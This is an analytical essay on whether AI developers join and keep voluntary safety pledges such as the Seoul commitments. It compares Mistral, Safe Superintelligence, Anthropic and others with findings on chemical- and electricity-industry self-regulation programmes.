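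Mistral's grade is fair evidence that it discloses little, but weaker evidence about what it does in private. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The evidence behind the grade also predates Mistral Large 4, so the experts couldn't consider the outside testing that Mistral arranged in October.

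Some indicators measure opinions as well as conduct. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could reject that statement and still keep all its promises. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute doesn't publish their individual grades.

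The indicator on the Seoul commitments is more useful here because it concerns a specific promise. Seven of the nine companies had signed, and five of those had published a framework. The two that hadn't were Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu. Even this indicator can be wrong. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index recorded that Z.ai had published a framework and was implementing it. Stelling and colleagues also found no framework from the company, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake or a generous reading of another document.

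The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, but the source is Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had published frameworks, and they got the highest grades in the index. Publishing a framework is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a promise as demanding as a pause.

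### What it means when a study leaves a company out

| Study | Latest evidence | Companies scored | Mistral | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | 16 signatories of the White House commitments | Left out, as it wasn't a signatory | Left out, as they weren't signatories |
| Stelling and colleagues | Late 2025 | 12 Seoul signatories with a published framework | Left out because it had no framework | Left out, as they hadn't signed at Seoul |
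| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 9 leading developers | F | Left out, as none had released a leading model |

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI didn't exist when the White House collected its 2023 signatures, so their absence from the first study is no evidence about them. Their absence from the AI Safety Index isn't either, because the index mainly covers companies that have deployed the most capable models. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI also released their first open-weight models after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

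Stelling and colleagues left Mistral out of their framework scores because it had failed to publish a framework, so its absence counts against it. It is one of six signatories they list as having failed to publish. Leaving out these six makes the Seoul signatories as a group look better than they are. If each of the six had scored zero, the median score would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%.

### Why companies with poor records join

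AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have followed signatories for a decade. Researchers have done this for the chemical industry, where a trade association created a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Jennifer Nash, who studies such programmes, writes that they have emerged in industries the public thinks lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. For chemicals, a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

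Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The Seoul commitments give companies similar discretion.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Factories above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then calculated for each factory:

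relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a factory of that size and type

A company with a high average across its factories polluted more than was typical for its kind of business. Comparing similar businesses matters because a large pesticide maker will nearly always pollute more than a small soap maker, however well it manages its factories.

Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be in Responsible Care, as were larger companies, better-known ones and those that mainly made chemicals. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. The slower progress was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warn against concluding that the programme made members worse.

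The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress, even though companies that had made no pledge were improving at least as fast. Similarly, if better methods improve every AI developer's safety testing, signatories will be able to point to the improvement whether or not their pledge contributed to it.

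Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier in the study. The study also didn't measure accidents, which were a major reason for the programme.

King and Lenox say adverse selection partly explains who joined. Adverse selection happens when an offer attracts the people or companies its organisers least want. Companies with poor records gain the most from the good label a safety pledge provides, so they have the strongest reason to sign.

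Suppose a safety label is worth 10 to a company with a poor record and 4 to a company with a good one. Doing what the label promises would cost the first company 20 but would cost the second only 1, because it already does most of the work. If the organisers expel companies that don't do the work, only the second company gains by joining. If nobody checks, the company with the poor record can sign, do nothing and gain 10, while the company with the good record keeps its promise and gains 3. Over time the label will lose its value for both, as outsiders notice that companies with poor records have it too.

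Evidence from other industries fits this account. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Nash of more than 4,000 American companies and four trade-association programmes in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that did not disproportionately attract dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation, and with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the result.

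Lenox also points out that some companies do what a programme asks without joining it. They may already have their own system, or may think poor performers have damaged its reputation. So a company that hasn't signed isn't necessarily careless. Reflection AI, for example, wrote a safety framework without signing a shared pledge.

### Why companies that already do the work join

Companies may also sign because they already do most of what a pledge requires. Joining then adds little work, and they get public credit for what they would have done anyway. They may also hope the pledge will push competitors to spend as much as they do.

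Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found signs of both kinds of joining in one programme, Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000. American electricity companies that joined promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each company chose its own target, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time. The industry hoped the programme would make regulation unnecessary.

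The researchers studied 132 large electricity companies, about half of which took part. They counted a company as an early joiner if it signed at the official ceremony in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiations over the terms. Late joiners signed from the end of 1995 to 1998.

The companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in other ways, so a simple comparison of emissions could mislead. Delmas and Montes-Sancho therefore first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or never, based on factors such as its size, its past spending on pollution control and the politics of its state. They then tested whether those estimates predicted how much carbon dioxide the company emitted per unit of electricity.

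Early joiners cut their emissions more than companies that stayed out, but late joiners did not. When the researchers combined the two groups, they found no significant difference between joiners and companies that stayed out. Early joiners had spent more on pollution control before the programme began, and they were more visible and under more political pressure.

Late joiners had a different reason to sign, because staying out began to look bad once most of the industry's best-known companies had joined. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. A company in that position could escape the criticism by signing, and nobody would punish it if it then did little.

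The finding on late joiners is less certain, because only 18 of the 124 agreements date from after the ceremony (though one agreement could cover several companies). The study also doesn't prove that the programme caused the early joiners' cuts, because companies that had already invested in cleaner power might have continued to improve anyway.

The Seoul list allows a rough version of the same test. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the sixteen original signatories (63%) had published a framework, compared with two of the four that joined in February 2025 (50%). The difference means almost nothing with so few late signatories, since one more published framework would have put the late group ahead.

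### What this predicts for a young AI company

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a startup that is deciding whether to sign.

| | If adverse selection dominates | If low-cost joining dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to sign | A company that outsiders don't yet trust on safety | A company that already tests its models and has written rules |
| Most likely to stay out | A company with a good reputation, which needs the label less | A company that would have to hire people to do the work |
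| Safety framework | Late, vague or missing | Ready at signing or soon after |
| If someone starts checking | Signatories with poor records improve or leave | Little changes |

Under adverse selection, a startup with strong safety branding has less reason to sign, because its name or mission already gives it much of the benefit. If companies instead join mainly when doing so takes little extra work, the same startup should sign readily, as long as its branding reflects work it is already doing. A startup that doesn't sign may therefore not need the label, or it may not have done the work.

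A company's actions before it signs a pledge are more informative than the signature itself. If it had already published test results and rules for release, joining probably required little change. A company that still has published neither a year after signing probably signed to be seen as a signatory.

Under either explanation, careful and careless companies alike could behave just as they would have without signing the pledge. A pledge can still be useful in that case, because outsiders can hold a company to what it signed. But not everything that signatories do well can be credited to the pledge.

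### Where the comparison with older industries fails

King and Lenox could add up the pounds of each chemical a factory released every year. AI has no equivalent data, so outsiders mostly have to judge an AI company by what it chooses to publish. They can compare how much companies disclose, but a company that discloses more isn't always safer.

Young companies also don't have a past record to hide. Chemical companies had been polluting for decades when Responsible Care began, so it was clear which of them most needed a better image. A startup that has released nothing has no record to judge it by, though it might still want a safety label to attract staff or investors.

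The timing of a signature is also harder to interpret for AI companies. The electricity companies in the climate programme were established businesses that could choose when to join. An AI company may be late only because it was founded late, or because no government asked it to sign.

Averages are also less informative about severe risks, so a pledge can improve its signatories' average conduct and still fail at its main purpose. The air gets much cleaner when nine out of ten chemical companies cut their pollution. But when nine out of ten AI developers withhold models that could help someone make a biological weapon, they prevent much less harm if the tenth releases the weights of such a model.

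Some of these lessons apply to AI. One AI company's accident could bring regulation or public anger on all of them, as Bhopal did for chemical companies, so careful developers have a reason to want the others to sign. Careless developers can also benefit from the others' good reputation. In each case, companies are more tempted to sign and do little if nobody checks.

Nuclear power had much stronger checks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees, in earlier research, credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, when the institute was dissatisfied with a member, it gave its assessment to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry was also small, and its companies competed less than AI developers do.

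King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. The more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance, and they have a way to change their rules as they grow. The EU and California can now put legal pressure on some AI developers, but a startup below their thresholds has no regulator to enforce its safety promises, much like the early members of Responsible Care.

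## Does a safety mission predict joining and keeping pledges?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the strongest safety branding of the four companies but has joined no known pledge, while Mistral has the weakest and has joined the most. Four companies are too few to show that a safety mission makes a company less willing to sign, and there are more ordinary explanations for the pattern.

### The four companies compared

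A fair comparison needs a rating of each company's branding that doesn't depend on its conduct. The ratings here use only how a company describes its own purpose:

- Strong branding means that safety is the main purpose the company states.
- Partial branding means that safety is one of several stated aims.
- Weak branding means that the company presents some other purpose and mentions safety mainly in documents about particular products.

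The branding rating leaves out a company's safety framework. Counting it would raise the rating of every company that published one, so branding would seem to predict publishing.

SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are easy to rate on whether safety is their mission. SSI is named after its mission, while Thinking Machines made its safety promises in one paragraph of a launch statement about other things. Reflection AI is harder to rate. It mainly promotes openness, but it told investors that openness makes AI safer, so "partial" seems fair. Mistral promotes independence from foreign suppliers, and it launched Large 4 under the heading "Forged in Europe. Built for AI sovereignty."

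The table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

| Company | Safety branding | Joining | Publishing | Honouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Strong | No known pledge | No safety framework | Impossible to judge, as it has released nothing and its main promise has no test |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Partial | No known pledge | An approach to open weights, without thresholds or stop conditions | Broadly followed its approach, but has no published criteria to check against |
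| Reflection AI | Partial | No known pledge | A safety framework and detailed test results | Applied its framework to Beam, but hasn't clearly promised to withhold any model |
| Mistral | Weak | Seoul commitments, EU code, Paris Call and a child-safety pledge | No safety framework | Missed the Seoul deadline. Its conduct under the EU code is mostly private, and the Paris Call is too recent to judge |

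The two companies that only partly brand themselves around safety published the most. Someone could invent a reason for this too, such as that these companies have the most to prove.

### How often chance would give the same result

Suppose branding had nothing to do with who signed at Seoul. One of the four companies has strong safety branding, and one of the four signed. If the signature had gone to a company at random, the chances would have been:

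P(the safety-branded company signed) = 1/4

P(a different company signed) = 3/4

So if there is no connection between having a safety mission and signing pledges, we should expect the actual result three times in four. If SSI had been the only signatory, that would also have been poor evidence, because it would happen by luck one time in four.

No result from four companies could have been convincing. Even if two had strong safety branding and only those two had signed, that match would occur by chance 1 time in 6. With six companies split evenly, the probability falls to 1 in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with eight it falls to 1 in 70. A useful study would therefore need at least six companies with no exceptions to the pattern, or many more if there were some exceptions.

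The calculation is also generous because it assumes all four companies could have signed in May 2024, when only Mistral was publicly known. That leaves no other company to compare Mistral with.

The EU code is a fairer test because all four companies could have signed it from July 2025. But again only Mistral signed, so the odds are the same. Mistral's four signatures shouldn't count as four independent results, because a government planning a pledge will probably invite companies that have signed before.

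### Four more companies

Four other developers help by providing combinations of branding and conduct that are missing from the first table.

Anthropic is the best test of whether a safety mission predicts joining and keeping pledges, because it has both strong safety branding and a long record. It published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

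Magic makes AI for programmers but has described its mission as building safe AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people. It joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. METR (2025) lists Magic's AGI Readiness Policy fourth, ahead of the policies that several large companies issued just before the Paris summit, and the list seems to follow the order of publication. So Magic had probably written its policy before it joined.

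Inflection AI, which made the conversational assistant Pi, signed the pledge at the Seoul summit but had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff two months before the summit, so the company was already much smaller when it signed.

xAI signed at Seoul and had published only a draft when the deadline passed. The finished version is dated August 2025, about six months late. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index says that xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

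| Company | Safety branding | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework | Honouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | May 2024 | Published before signing | Kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause |
| Magic | Partial, arguably strong | February 2025 | Probably published before signing | Little public evidence |
| Inflection AI | Weak | May 2024 | None listed | Missed the deadline |
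| xAI | Weak | May 2024 | Draft first, then a finished version | Thresholds don't bind its release decisions |

These companies are all signatories, so the two tables can't be combined to calculate how often safety-branded companies sign. Mistral, xAI and Inflection AI signed with weak safety branding, so a company doesn't need a safety mission to sign. A safety mission doesn't guarantee signing either, since SSI has one and hasn't signed, and it doesn't always deter signing, since Anthropic has one and did sign. It might still make signing somewhat more or less likely, but a study of that would have to include companies that had the chance to sign and didn't.

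The evidence on keeping pledges is slightly better because the five signatories in the two tables made the same promise. Anthropic, Magic and xAI have published safety frameworks, while Mistral and Inflection AI apparently haven't. But 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories (60%) had published one by December 2025, so Anthropic did what most signatories did.

If Magic's safety branding counts as strong, a safety mission looks like a better predictor of keeping the pledge. Both signatories with strong safety branding published a framework, compared with one of the other three. However, because three of the five companies published one, two companies picked at random would both have done so 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4).

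On the harder promise to halt, strong branding doesn't seem to have helped, since Anthropic weakened its promise much as less safety-branded companies did.

### Other explanations

Founding date explains who signed at Seoul better than safety branding does. All five signatories in the tables date from 2023 or earlier, while Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which didn't sign, became publicly known later. DeepSeek is an exception, since it also dates from 2023 but didn't sign. Founding date doesn't explain who published a safety framework. Mistral is older than Reflection AI and had a deadline to publish one, but only Reflection AI has one.

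Mistral may sign so many pledges because of its country and its relations with government. It is a French company, and both the EU code and the Paris Call came from governments it deals with at home. But Reflection AI also works closely with its own government, supplying models to American national laboratories, and it has signed nothing. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the United States did not, so American companies didn't need to wait for their government.

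SSI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI fit the idea that companies write safety documents when they have a model to release. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI published theirs around the time of their first open-weight releases. Mistral doesn't fit, because it has released models for years without publishing a framework. Having a model also didn't lead Thinking Machines Lab or Reflection AI to sign any shared safety pledges.

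Releasing open weights could make a company reluctant to promise much, but the evidence is mixed. Mistral has no framework and Thinking Machines Lab has no stop conditions, which fits this explanation. But Reflection AI and Meta both have frameworks, and Meta's covers open release. SSI and Inflection AI have no framework, even though they had no open-weight business to protect.

The Paris Call was also written with open-weight developers in mind. In the text on Government.nl, developers' promise to be able to shut down models covers only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights. Mistral could therefore sign without changing its business, and Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI probably could too.

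Customers may demand safety documents. Reflection AI has government customers and a detailed safety report, although it isn't known whether any customer asked for one. SSI has no customers and no report. But Mistral has no framework and still sells to banks, manufacturers and public bodies. Its pitch for Large 4 suggests that these customers mainly want to control where a model runs and to know that nobody will cut off their access. A bank could care about both without asking when Mistral would refuse to release a model.

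Legal duty probably explains Mistral's signature on the EU code. It may also explain why some companies have expanded their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But legal duty can't explain Reflection AI's framework, which no law required, or Anthropic's first policy, which came out before these laws took effect.

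With this many explanations and so few companies, one of them would probably fit by accident. Suppose a trait is as likely as not to apply to each of the four companies. The chance that it separates Mistral from the other three, in either direction, is 2 in 16, or 1/8. The chance that at least one of six unrelated traits does so is:

1 − (7/8)^6 ≈ 55%

Founding date still deserves more weight than the other explanations because it is more than a correlation. As for publishing frameworks, Anthropic and probably Magic had already written theirs before they signed, which fits the idea that companies join when doing so adds little work. None of the six explanations accounts for both Reflection AI having a framework and Mistral lacking one.

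### The case that a mission matters

The best reason to think that a safety mission affects conduct is that some companies have made sacrifices for theirs. SSI has gone without product revenue since it was founded, and Sutskever refused Meta's offer to buy it. Signing a pledge requires little sacrifice, so it may be a poor test of whether a company is serious about safety.

How strongly his refusal suggests sincerity depends on how often an insincere founder would also refuse. Suppose half of founders with safety missions are sincere, 80% of the sincere ones would refuse such an offer, and 40% of the others would refuse because they hoped for a better price later. A refusal would then raise the chance that a founder is sincere from 50% to 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). In this invented example, a refusal is evidence of sincerity but still leaves a one-in-three chance that the founder is insincere.

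SSI may also be doing careful safety research that outsiders can't see. If so, a comparison based on signatures and published documents would miss most of what its mission has achieved. But any secretive company could make the same defence, so this possibility is a reason for uncertainty more than a point in SSI's favour.

Anthropic provides better evidence because more of its work is public. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy led it to build systems that screen users' questions and its models' answers for dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. It turned on the wider set of safeguards that includes these systems in May 2025. It also supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help with biology, but the results were ambiguous.

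According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't allow unrestricted use of its model. (The institute's reviewers still criticised some of its military work.)

So a safety mission could affect how a company spends money and what it refuses to do, even if it doesn't affect which pledges the company signs. Founders who trust their own judgement might even see less need to let others hold them to a promise. That would be consistent with SSI's behaviour, but the public would then have to take the founders' word that they are following their mission.

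### When the mission becomes a reason to continue

Anthropic's change of policy is also the strongest evidence on the other side. Under the old policy, Anthropic set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will keep its existing safeguards regardless, but some of the most demanding measures, such as protecting model weights against theft by governments, are now only recommendations. The new version also drops the commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

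Anthropic said it made the change mainly because tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without outside help. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

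The last argument is a reason to doubt that a safety mission guarantees a pause. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Its mission then gives it a reason to continue when the promise requires it to stop. A company that cared only about profit would also want to continue, but it couldn't justify that to itself on safety grounds. SSI could face the same temptation, since it has promised both to advance as fast as possible and to keep safety ahead.

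According to Huxiu's *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly said that companies in a race have to cut corners, though he still thought Anthropic was by far the most responsible developer. The article says he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. One former employee's opinion doesn't prove that Anthropic did so in any particular case, but he had a large financial reason to stay quiet.

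Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was on course to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

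They also think the new policy is better in some ways. Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to include models it uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risk. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. But Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress, and the reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

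Anthropic's mission seems to have led to more testing and disclosure than most companies offer, but it didn't protect the one promise that might have required a large sacrifice. If that is true of the company with the longest record of safety work, a mission statement alone should count for very little when a company has no record. Mission statements can also change. Huxiu notes that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission in its US tax filing.

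### Not joining and breaking a promise

SSI and Mistral have both fallen short. Mistral accepted a shared safety pledge but didn't meet it, while SSI hasn't accepted any, so outsiders have no agreed standard to hold it to.

Mistral's failure damages trust more than SSI's absence does. Governments and the public could reasonably have believed that a framework was coming, and the hosts of the Seoul summit could present Mistral as a company that was managing its severe risks. SSI made no promise for anyone to rely on. Mistral's missed deadline is also better evidence of how it will treat its next promise, while SSI's absence could mean that it is careless, that it dislikes publicity or that nobody asked it to join.

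SSI's failure could still be more dangerous, because the harm depends on what a company is building as well as on how honest it has been. If SSI builds a superintelligence without having promised any tests, outside review or conditions for stopping, it could skip them without breaking its word.

Critics need to object both to companies that break their pledges and to companies that haven't signed any. Otherwise, a company can avoid criticism by promising nothing, or by signing everything and doing no work.

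Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund largely agree. They think Anthropic's alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise on paper and use its exceptions, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding.

They are right that honesty is better than a promise nobody intends to keep, and Mistral could have taken this route too. But Anthropic also promised at Seoul not to release a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds. Under its new policy, it could report that the overall risk was too high and release the model anyway, which would be inconsistent with the Seoul promise even if the report was honest.

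Open revision also has a weakness, because a company will most want to revise a promise to pause when pausing is expensive, and the promise is only useful if it holds then. Anthropic's new policy took effect the day it was announced. A pledge could require companies to give several months' notice before weakening a commitment, so that governments, customers and other signatories could respond while the old commitment still applied.
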